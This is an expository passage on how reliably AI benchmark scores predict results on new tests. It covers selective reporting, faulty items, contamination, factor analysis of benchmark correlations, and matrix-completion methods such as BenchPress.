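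Attempts to measure the effect of settings can go wrong. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a bug that kept changes to the format of multiple-choice questions from reaching the model. On two benchmarks, every changed question produced the same prompt as the original, so a researcher could have concluded that the model was insensitive to format.

### Selective reporting

Developers choose which benchmarks to run and which results to publish. If they omit weak results, the published scores overstate their systems' overall performance. Measuring that overstatement directly would require the unpublished scores, but researchers can check whether the gaps in public records look random.

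Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compiled records for 62 systems and found that the missing data differed between open and closed systems. All 35 systems with downloadable weights had estimates of training computation, but only 8 of the 27 closed systems did. The evaluation group METR's measurements of the length of task that a system can complete were available for 26 closed systems and no open ones. Only seven systems had both figures. Costa selected the systems for a particular analysis, so these proportions do not describe all AI models. The gaps also reflect commercial secrecy and METR's choice of systems to test, so they do not show that developers hid poor scores.

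Hiding poor scores could make forecasts too high. Suppose a system's results on ten equally hard benchmarks vary around its general level with a standard deviation of 10 points, and its developer publishes only the best five. On average, the published scores will be about 7 points above the general level and the unpublished ones about 7 points below it. A forecaster who expects the unpublished scores to match the published ones will overestimate them by about 15 points.

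A missing score is not necessarily a low one, because developers can also have good reasons to omit a result. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that OpenAI stopped reporting this score because models had seen some of the items in training.

### Faulty items and grading

A system can also fail an item because the item or its grading is wrong. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check items from six physics benchmarks. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists blamed the items or the graders for 148 of the 152 apparent failures they examined, and the model for the other four.

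On one problem in the benchmark PHYBench, the automatic grader gave no credit for the answer P/(3√6), although it equals the reference answer, √6P/18. Before the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 26.5% on PHYBench, the lowest of three models, and the highest scored 46.5%. Afterwards, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 90.2%, slightly ahead of the other two at 89.9% and 87.6%. The corrections reduced the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 20 points to 2.6.

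The size of some corrections depends on how the auditors chose items. On four benchmarks, they checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so flawed questions that it had passed stayed in the test. One of these benchmarks was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions. The audit reduced it from 202 questions to 116, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing 86 failed questions would by itself raise the score to about 82%, so the exclusions could account for the whole increase. If those questions are unanswerable, the higher score is still the better estimate. But the procedure favours GPT-5.6-Sol over its rivals, because only GPT-5.6-Sol's failures determined which questions the auditors checked.

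CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, gives cleaner evidence. The auditors repaired 29 of its 50 questions, removed one and kept the same grading method. After these changes, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Evaluators can also report different scores for the same model on the same questions. Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, reported that GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32.3% on 70 challenges from CritPt, a research-level physics benchmark. Ansari and colleagues measured 82.6% on 56 of those challenges before changing any wording. The 14 omitted challenges can't account for most of the 50-point gap. Ansari and colleagues used their own grading and derived their own reference answers because they did not have the official ones.

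Hand-checking is slow, so some researchers use statistics to find suspicious items. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, flagged items on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones by more than chance would explain. They flagged 48% to 58% of items in the science benchmark GPQA and 4% to 8% in the mathematics benchmark MATH, depending on which models they used. A flagged item is worth checking but may not be defective, because a stronger model may lack a piece of knowledge that a weaker one has.

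*AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes a study of twelve multiple-choice benchmarks in which removing items with writing errors changed model rankings more than removing items at random.

Hardware affects the results of tests that measure how much an AI agent can speed up a program. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reran the official solutions to 740 tasks on four types of machine. The solutions met their benchmark's own validity rules on every run for 411 of 498 tasks in SWE-fficiency, but for only 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf.

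### Contamination and rebuilt tests

*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched a large collection of web text that developers use for training and found 27.7% of the items in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 32.6% of those in the science test ARC-Challenge. Finding an item there does not prove that a particular model trained on it, or that training on it changed the model's answer.

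A *rebuilt test* measures how much familiarity with the old items affects scores. Researchers write new items using the old test's procedure, then compare the same systems' scores on both versions. A lower score on the new items suggests that familiarity inflated the old score, provided that the new items are no harder.

This condition failed for the rebuilt ImageNet test, on which models scored lower but kept almost the same order. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, found that the relation between old and new accuracy was close to a straight line:

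new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model with 80% on the old test would therefore get about 69% on the new one. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones. If models had become too closely adapted to the old images, later models should have lost more, because their developers had tuned them on those images for longer. Accuracy also returned almost to its original level when only the easiest new images were used, so Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. The line predicts scores on the new test well, but fitting it required results from that test, which a forecaster facing a cold start does not have.

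*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that imitate the benchmark GSM8K, to re-test language models. People given 15 minutes on each set solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was not noticeably harder. Some models still did up to 8% worse on it, and models that were more likely to generate the old problems tended to drop more. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop.

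More recent models do show drops on harder problems. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, used a language model to turn old problems into programs that generate new versions and compute their answers. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and included two comparison sets to check whether rewriting itself made problems harder:

| Problems | Original items | New versions | Change |
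|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (easy, widely circulated) | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME (hard, less widely used) | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 (hard, widely circulated) | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 (hard, circulated for longer) | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

All 16 models scored lower on the new versions of both AIME tests. Their ranking stayed mostly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.81 for AIME 2024 and 0.88 for AIME 2025, where 1 would mean an identical order. But GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth on AIME 2024, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points.

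Familiarity with the original problems is a plausible explanation, but each AIME test has only 30 of them, and all the models answered the same new versions. If those versions happened to be harder, every model's score would fall. Cheng and colleagues reduced this concern by generating new versions with two other language models. Scores again dropped about twice as much for AIME 2024 as for AIME 2025.

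Coding benchmarks show similar drops. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reran MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 known programming tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the changed ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. The changed tasks may be harder, so familiarity with the originals may not explain the whole drop.

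The same paper reports more direct evidence of contamination in *base models*, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. The researchers gave four base models items from 20 benchmarks and let them keep writing after they had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other test questions and their answers, including 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. When the researchers marked every reproduced item as failed, the model's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first place to last. Two of the other models lost less than 1.5 points each.

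Marking reproduced items as failed probably overcorrects, because the model might have solved some of them anyway. On GSM8K, the model scored 91.2% overall and reproduced 80.1% of the items. It also passed about 86% of the items it did not reproduce, although it may have seen some of those in training too.

Contamination distorts scores most when the test items are also faulty. OpenAI found that models trained on SWE-bench Verified problems were more likely to pass them, because some tests check for details that the problem descriptions leave out.

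### Unequal preparation

A model can also gain an advantage by training on similar tasks without seeing the test items. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, removed this advantage by giving every model the same preparation. For each of 24 benchmarks, they trained a separate copy of each of 61 models on the benchmark's training examples and then ran the test.

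Before this training, the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings of models was 0.52 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. At that level, about 76% of pairs of models are in the same order on both benchmarks. After training, the average was 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

This suggests that unequal preparation caused much of the original disagreement. Once every model has been prepared, a ranking on one benchmark better predicts the ranking on another. A company that plans to train a model on its own task could use such rankings to choose a starting model.

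Rankings of models without further training may still disagree, and further training may change how the models rank. Someone who plans to use a model as it is needs to predict its performance without further training, which partly reflects any preparation the model has already had. The study also covers only how models rank, not how high they score. Its models had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current systems, and it excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies such as training that failed to improve more than a fifth of the models.

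### How each defect biases a prediction

The table assumes that the old scores have the defect and the new test does not.

| Defect in the old scores | Predicted level | Predicted order |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | No fixed direction, but too high for a system chosen for its top score | Close pairs may swap |
| Better harness or settings than in the new test | Too high | Favours systems that the old configuration suited |
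| Worse harness or settings than in the new test | Too low | Penalises systems that the old configuration did not suit |
| Omission of weak results | Too high | Favours developers that omit more |
| Correct answers marked wrong | Too low | Penalises systems whose answers the grader misreads |
| Contamination | Too high | Favours systems that saw more of the items |
| Training aimed at the old test | Too high | Favours systems with more of this training |

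Sampling error tends to make predictions for top scorers too high, because their scores are partly good luck. Suppose ten equally able systems, each with a true pass rate of 70%, take a test of 100 items. If their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 77% on average. On a second test of the same difficulty, that system should score about 70%.

An error in an old score can also grow when a forecaster uses it to predict a harder test. The average AIME 2024 score was 84.5% on the original problems and 70.3% on the new versions, a gap of 14 points. A forecaster using the Rasch model for a test one logit harder would predict 66.7% from the first score and 46.5% from the second, a gap of 20 points.

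If the new test has the same defect as the old one, correcting the old score can make the prediction worse. A model trained on the answers to two public benchmarks will probably do well on both, so its inflated score on one may accurately predict its published score on the other. The corrected score is the better starting point for predicting results on private, newly written items.

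## Correlations between tests and the common factors behind them

Even accurate scores help predict results on a new test only if performance on different tests is related. AI systems that do well on one benchmark do tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's results on mental tests and proposed a single underlying ability, general intelligence, to explain it. *Factor analysis*, the statistical method that grew out of this work, estimates a few unobserved numbers for each test-taker that could account for the correlations among many scores.

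### How factor analysis works

Researchers first standardise the scores, which means rescaling each benchmark's results to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a single factor, the model in Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, then reduces to:

score = loading × factor + error

The *factor* is the system's value on the unobserved quantity. A benchmark's *loading* measures how strongly its scores depend on the factor. The error covers everything specific to that benchmark, such as odd formatting or luck. If there are several factors, each benchmark has a loading on each one, and the model adds up the factors' contributions.

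In the one-factor model, the expected correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Suppose there are two mathematics benchmarks and two coding benchmarks, and every pair has a correlation of 0.64. A single factor with a loading of 0.8 on each benchmark explains all six correlations, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the correlation is 0.9 within each subject but still 0.64 between subjects, no set of loadings on one factor fits all six, and the model needs another factor to separate mathematics from coding.

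*Principal component analysis*, a related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. It does not separate shared variance from errors specific to one benchmark, so its percentages of explained variance are not directly comparable with those from factor analysis.

Standardising also removes information about how hard each benchmark is. A factor model might predict that a system will score one standard deviation above average on a new benchmark. That means a score of 55% if other systems average 40% with a standard deviation of 15 points, but only 15% if they average 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points. A forecaster who has no results from the new benchmark can't tell which applies, so correlations among old benchmarks are more useful for predicting how systems will rank than what they will score.

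### Choosing the number of factors

Adding factors never worsens the fit to the earlier scores, so researchers need a rule for when to stop adding them. Most rules use *eigenvalues*, which measure how much variance each successive component captures. For 12 standardised benchmarks, the eigenvalues add to 12, so a component with an eigenvalue of 1 captures as much variance as one benchmark contributes.

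Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of those from tables of random numbers of the same size. The difference matters for small tables, where chance alone can produce eigenvalues well above 1. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed nine models on six benchmarks and found a second eigenvalue of 1.49. Kaiser's rule would keep that component, but the threshold from random tables was 1.92, so parallel analysis kept only one component.

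The choice of rule can therefore change how many abilities a study reports. Using the same data, Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found one factor with parallel analysis and four with a criterion that compares how well models fit. The number of factors also affects how dominant the largest one looks. In a one-factor model, that factor explains 100% of the common variance by construction, so a share such as 75% depends on how many other factors the researcher extracted.

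### Early studies of language models

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues published the first factor analysis of language models. They studied 29 models released between June 2021 and January 2023 and identified three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The three-factor model did not meet the usual standards of fit, which they attributed to the small sample.

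In 2024 Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. They expected the tests to group by abilities from a theory of human intelligence, but a statistical model with those groups did not fit acceptably. Their final model had a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. In human tests, the first component usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, according to Krakauer.

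These studies used different models, tests and statistical procedures, so they do not show that three abilities merged into one between 2023 and 2024. Model size is a possible explanation for the largest factor in each study. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model. In Ilić and Gignac's study, size explained about 25% of the variation in the general factor.

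### Model size as an explanation

Two benchmarks can be correlated without testing any common skill if larger models do better on both. If size explains 70% of the variation in scores on each benchmark and the remaining variation is unrelated, the correlation will be 0.7 among models of mixed sizes but zero among models of the same size. Scores on one benchmark would then not help predict which of two models of the same size does better on the other.

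Kearns measured how scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language puzzles, correlate across 4,395 openly available models. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the part of each score that model size predicted. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but a substantial part remains.

Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in such data is a proxy for size. In a standard factor model of the 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. In Kearns's preferred model, which includes size and converts scores to a scale similar to logits, the largest factor accounted for only 41% and the next for 36%. However, converting the scores without including size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%. The change of scale can therefore explain the dominant factor's decline without an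 adjustment for size.

Another experiment by Kearns also suggests that the other tests contain information about more than model size. Kearns hid one task at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the hidden task to fit the relation between those capabilities and scores on that task, and predicted the scores of the top 20%.

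| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Factors, with model size included | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 |

The errors are on Kearns's converted scale, not in percentage points. The difference between factors and principal components was within the range of chance, but both were far more accurate than size alone. Predictions for stronger models varied in accuracy across tasks. With the factor method, the squared error was 0.08 for a task about reading a table of penguins but 5.88 for one about working out when events happened. The factor method's average error was lower on the weaker models used for fitting, at 0.86, than on the stronger ones.

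### Epoch AI's capability scale

A single number per system can still be useful for prediction, whatever it reflects. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a scale of this kind, which Epoch AI now uses in its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale gives each system a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

predicted score = 1/(1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

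This resembles the Rasch model, but it applies to whole benchmarks instead of single items and adds a slope, which reflects how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a small gain in capability makes nearly all of them solvable at once.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that were tested on different ones. Suppose that an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 1 and that the old one has a difficulty of 0. Model X scores 80% on the old benchmark, so its capability is 1.39. It scores 50% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 1.39. Model Y was tested only on the new benchmark and scored 73%, which gives it a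 capability of 2.38. The equation therefore predicts a score of about 92% for Y on the old benchmark.

The fitting procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the squared errors, so the connection between two benchmarks rarely depends on a single model. Ho and colleagues dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks to strengthen these connections. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

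The scale cannot predict scores on a benchmark that no system has taken, because a benchmark's difficulty is estimated from scores. Low scores from a few systems may not be enough either. Suppose a system scores 2% on a new benchmark. With a slope of 2, the benchmark's difficulty is 1.95 units above the system's capability, but with a slope of 4 it is 0.97 units above. A system one unit more capable, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, would score 13% in the first case and 53% in the second. Similarly, Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks are probably too high because few models have done well on them.

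Ho and colleagues used R², the share of variation that a prediction explains, to measure how closely the fitted equation matched actual scores. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. They had fitted the scale to these same scores, so the figures do not show how well it would predict scores on a newly added benchmark. A direct test would fix the systems' capability estimates before adding the benchmark, estimate the benchmark's difficulty and slope from a few scores, and then predict the rest.

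Ho and colleagues also compared capability with a measure from outside the scale, METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models with both measures and kept the rest for validation. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond scores alone and a median of 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. Combining benchmarks therefore worked better than using a typical single one. However, the line was fitted to known time horizons, so the comparison doesn't show how well capability would predict performance on a test with no results.

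Some systems do not fit a single scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A single ability number can't represent such specialities. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes Epoch AI's own warning that a specialised model may get a low rating despite being very capable in its field.

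### Zhu's tests of one factor against several

Zhu tested whether several numbers per system predict better than one. Zhu used the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, which runs every system under the same harness. A snapshot from July 2026 had 548 configurations, many of them the same model with different reasoning settings. Of these, 421 had enough scores across 12 benchmarks to meet Zhu's coverage rule, and the main results come from the 96 that had all 12 scores.

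Four of the benchmarks are *economic*, meaning they imitate paid work or tasks that require using tools over many steps. GDPval covers professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 covers command-line work, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking involve helping simulated customers. The other eight cover areas such as science, coding and following instructions. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

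Zhu set four hypotheses, one of them in two parts, and their thresholds before the analysis:

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of common variance | 74.5%: met |
| That factor follows release date | R² of at least 0.30, the highest of any factor | 0.505: met |
| Adjusting for date weakens it | Share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points: not met |
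| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor | Only one factor kept: not met |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Gain of 0.037: met with linear methods |

To adjust for release date, Zhu estimated each benchmark's trend over time, subtracted it from the scores and repeated the factor analysis. The dominant factor's share fell 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the size of the change was highly uncertain, ranging from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. The adjusted result shows how closely benchmark scores correlate across systems after allowing for release date. The adjustment does not remove an error from the scores, because release date reflects everything that has changed in newer models, including real improvement.

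The missed threshold matters little in itself. Zhu had chosen 15 points after misreading Kearns as showing that adjusting for size caused the fall from 72% to 41%. Zhu had also planned to use one row per base model, and the share fell by 24.1 points in that version of the data. Zhu kept the analysis of configurations as the main one and reported that the hypothesis was not met.

The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under parallel analysis. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks had loadings of at least 0.50 on the same factor. But Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, had a loading of 0.82 on it, higher than the loadings of two of the economic benchmarks. The factor may therefore reflect working through long tasks with tools more than economic value. The loading estimates were also imprecise, and the one for τ²-Bench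 ranged from 0.10 to 0.78.

### Better prediction from several factors

To test prediction, Zhu removed one economic benchmark at a time and summarised each configuration's results on the other 11, either as a simple average or as three factors. Zhu then split the 96 configurations into five groups, used four to fit a statistical model relating the summary to scores on the removed benchmark, and predicted the scores of the fifth. Zhu repeated this with each group left out in turn, so that every configuration had a prediction.

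The average alone explained 77% of the variation in economic scores. Release date and model size explained only 46%, so scores on the other tests contained useful information beyond both. With three factors, the share explained rose from 77% to 81%. The mean squared error fell from about 0.22 by 0.037 (uncertainty range 0.019 to 0.055), and the typical error fell from 0.474 to 0.433 standard deviations. On a benchmark whose scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error would fall from 7.1 points to 6.5.

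The gain was positive on all four benchmarks, although the range for τ²-Bench included zero. It was almost the same, at 0.038, when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model. Using two to five factors also beat the average, with gains between 0.021 and 0.059. Three factors also gave better predictions on seven of the other eight benchmarks, so the improvement was not specific to economic benchmarks.

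These results come from *ridge regression*, which predicts a score as a weighted sum and discourages large weights. Another linear method gave a similar gain of 0.036. But replacing the average with three factors made predictions worse on all four benchmarks for methods based on decision trees, which group systems by whether a value is above or below a threshold. Squared error increased by 0.23 for random forests and 0.18 for gradient boosting.

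Zhu's plan did not specify which method to use. Ridge regression was the most accurate both with the average and with three factors, which is a good reason to prefer it. Tree methods may also struggle to learn from several inputs with fewer than 80 configurations to train on. Still, the advantage of several factors depends on the choice of method, which Zhu made after fixing the hypotheses. The evidence that the hypotheses came first is also limited, because Zhu deposited the plan publicly only afterwards. File records show that Zhu saved it 59 minutes before capturing the leaderboard, but the leaderboard was already public.

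Parallel analysis can keep one factor even though three predict better, because a component too weak to pass its threshold can still improve predictions slightly. The second component needed an eigenvalue above 1.57, but its observed value was 0.91. A dominant factor also does not guarantee good predictions by itself. When Zhu used only the largest of the three factors, it explained 11% of the variation in economic scores, far less than the simple average did. According to Zhu's reproducibility notes, the data only weakly determine this factor's direction.

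Each prediction drew on about 77 other configurations' scores on the target benchmark, which showed how hard it was and how it related to the other tests. This helps explain why the average worked so well here when a system's general level did no better than guessing 50% in the experiment by Shan and colleagues. The 11 predictors also included the other three economic benchmarks. A forecaster facing an entirely new kind of economic test would have neither advantage.

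### Changes between generations of systems

Reynolds argues that a strong general factor describes the models and tests in the sample but does not by itself justify predictions about later systems. As an example, Reynolds cites Krakauer's finding that the first principal component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 64% after reasoning models arrived.

Krakauer compiled published scores for 39 models and divided them into four periods. The comparison uses MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, and includes only models with scores on all four:

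| Period | Models | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

The last figure is weak evidence of a change because, as Krakauer acknowledges, four models are too few for parallel analysis on four benchmarks. With a table that small, even unrelated scores would give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average. When Krakauer combined the periods, adding models in order of release, the first component always explained more than 90% of the variance. But the large gap between early and recent models makes every benchmark look closely related when the periods are combined.

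Adding GPQA Diamond to the four benchmarks gives somewhat better evidence. The first component then explained 92% of the variance between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% between April and September 2024, before reasoning models arrived. Krakauer attributes this fall to developers adopting different approaches and specialising. However, each period had only seven models, and parallel analysis kept one component in both. Some of the fall could also come from benchmarks becoming too easy. When most systems score near the maximum, luck and faulty items explain more of the remaining differences, which weakens correlations even if the systems have not specialised.

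Krakauer also reports that the first component's weights changed when DeepSeek V3 was added to the five-benchmark data, turning its direction by 6.4 degrees. This is a small change, although Krakauer calls it a "Great Rotation". The similarity between the old and new weights was 0.99, where 1 means identical proportions.

More recent data still suggest a general factor. In Zhu's 96 configurations from July 2026, the first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance across 12 benchmarks, and parallel analysis kept one factor even after the adjustment for date. Zhu's data cover different benchmarks and a wider range of release dates than Krakauer's, so comparing the two can't show whether the factor has become stronger or weaker.

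A dominant factor can also barely predict some benchmarks. Among Krakauer's nine models with scores on six benchmarks, parallel analysis kept one component, which accounted for more than 70% of the variation in MMLU, MATH, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its weight on HumanEval, the programming test, was less than half its weight on those four, so it accounted for only about 15% of the variation there. A forecaster who knew the general level of one of these models exactly would still have known little about how it compared with the others at programming.

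## Experiments that hide known scores and try to recover them

Scores on some benchmarks correlate with scores on others, so they can help predict them. To measure how accurate these predictions are, researchers can hide known scores in a score matrix and predict them from the rest. The error depends heavily on which scores they hide.

### Random and structured hiding on BIG-bench

An early experiment with large language models used BIG-bench, a collection of language tasks from many contributors. For *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), Ye, Fu and colleagues gathered 56,143 results from 51 models on 313 tasks. The models came from six families, including Google's PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3, and the prompts contained zero to five worked examples. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict each result from the model's family and size, the task and the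 number of worked examples.

They first hid a random tenth of the results, which the network predicted with an R² of 0.95 and a root-mean-square error of 5.0 points. But hiding results at random makes them easier to predict. When a model's score with two worked examples is hidden, its scores on the same task with one and three examples usually remain visible, and the missing score tends to be close to them.

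Ye and colleagues then hid results in larger blocks, which removed these near-copies:

| Hidden results | R² | Root-mean-square error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single results at random | 0.95 | 5.0 |
| All results of one model on one task | 0.93 | 6.2 |
| All results of one family on one task | 0.89 | 7.4 |
| All results of several families on a group of tasks | 0.86 | 8.4 |
| All results of the largest GPT-3 model | 0.70 | 13.1 |
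| All results of the largest PaLM model | 0.15 | 27.1 |

In the test that hid several families' scores on a group of tasks, those families still had scores on other tasks, and the tasks still had scores from other families. A forecaster is in the same position when predicting how a new system with some results will do on an old benchmark. For the largest PaLM model, the network had no scores, so it had to extrapolate from two smaller PaLM models and the other families. It explained almost none of the variation. Adding a tenth of the model's own results to the training data raised R² to 0.68 and reduced the error to 16.7 points. Two models are too few to show how large the error typically is for a bigger model, but both errors were far above those for the other kinds of hiding.

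Much of the network's accuracy came from estimating how hard each task was. In the test with several hidden families, adding one number for the model to one for the task gave an R² of 0.62, compared with the network's 0.86. Within each task, the network's ranking of models had a Kendall's tau of only 0.42 with the true ranking, which means that it ordered about 71% of pairs correctly. The general level of scores on a task was therefore easier to predict than the order of the models, because other models' results on the same task showed how hard it was. For a task with no earlier results (a cold start), the network would have no basis for a prediction, since it identified each task only by its name.

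When the network made large errors, it often predicted too high a score. In some of the worst cases, it predicted sudden jumps in ability that never happened.

### How BenchPress fills in a score

*Matrix completion* is the general name for estimating the empty cells of a table from the filled ones. Film recommendation services use it to guess how a viewer would rate a film from other viewers' ratings. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used it to build BenchPress, which predicts the missing scores in their matrix of public results. The method has five steps:

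1. Convert each percentage score to a logit. Scores on other scales, such as ratings from programming contests, stay as they are.
2. Standardise each benchmark's results, using its mean and standard deviation.
3. Give each model an offset, which is its average standardised score on the benchmarks it has taken. The full equation also contains an overall level and an offset for each benchmark, but standardisation leaves both close to zero.
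4. Add a correction for the particular pairing of model and benchmark. Each model has two numbers and each benchmark has two numbers, and the correction is the sum of their products.
5. Reverse the standardisation and the logit to get a percentage.

Suppose a benchmark has a mean logit of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.9, and a model has an offset of +1.0. The model's two numbers are 0.5 and −0.4, and the benchmark's are 0.4 and 1.0. The correction is 0.5 × 0.4 + (−0.4) × 1.0 = −0.2, so the standardised prediction is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The predicted logit is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.92, or a score of about 71.5%. The benchmark's mean alone would have given 55%, and the mean with the model's offset 75%.

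BenchPress starts with random values for the numbers used in the correction. It holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed while it finds the models' numbers that best fit the known scores, then holds the models' numbers fixed while it solves for the benchmarks' numbers, and repeats. A penalty on large values discourages it from fitting noise, which is a risk because a benchmark needs only eight scores to enter the matrix. The final prediction is the average of ten runs from different starting values.

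Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two numbers per model after trying different numbers of factors in a simpler completion method without offsets. That method's error on hidden scores was lowest with two factors and rose with more. One factor followed general capability. The other contrasted benchmarks for coding and long documents with those for web search and competition mathematics. BenchPress adds its two-number correction to each model's offset, so it describes each model with three numbers in total.

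They also report that two components explain over 90% of the variance in parts of the matrix without gaps. Those parts are small, so this is weaker evidence for choosing two factors than the experiments with hidden scores, which test that choice more directly. The widest part covers 13 benchmarks but only six models, and after centring, scores from six models can have at most five components.

### Accuracy when half the scores are missing

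In the main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos randomly hid half of each model's known scores and used BenchPress to predict them from the rest of the matrix. The median error was 4.6 points. Using each benchmark's average as the prediction gave a median error of about 10 points.

The researchers compared 84 combinations of a score transformation and a prediction method, and the most accurate ones had nearly equal errors. Some methods based on regressions between pairs of benchmarks or models were about as accurate as BenchPress, but they made no prediction for at least 14% of the hidden scores, whereas BenchPress predicted all of them.

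The results also held on other data. BenchPress had a median error of 4.4 points on an August 2026 update of the matrix, which has 129 models and 253 benchmarks. The researchers also built matrices from two public collections of evaluation results, HELM and Every Eval Ever. BenchPress had a median error of 2.9 points on both. Predicting each benchmark's median gave an error of 4.1 points on HELM and 7.0 on Every Eval Ever, so BenchPress's error was 30% and 59% lower, respectively.

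These tests can hide only published scores, so they would not reveal any overestimates from selective reporting. The published scores also come from different harnesses and reasoning settings. BenchPress predicts roughly the score that would be published for a model, which may differ from its score in a controlled test.

BenchPress also preserved most rankings. It ordered two models correctly 92.1% of the time when their scores were at least five points apart, 88.0% when they were at least two points apart, and 83.8% across all untied pairs. At least one score in each pair was hidden, but the other could be a real one, which makes the comparison easier. Identifying the top models was harder, and on a typical benchmark BenchPress found 72.4% of those in the true top tenth, which often contains only one or two models.

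### Choosing which benchmarks to run

A developer with a limited budget might run a few benchmarks and use BenchPress to predict the others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the best benchmarks to run by adding one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduced the error across the matrix. The first five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, the Codeforces programming rating and ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. With these, the median error was 3.93 points. When they limited the search to cheap benchmarks, they again got GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, along with a code-editing test and two mathematics tests, and the error was 4.55 points. Sets of benchmarks chosen at random gave clearly larger errors.

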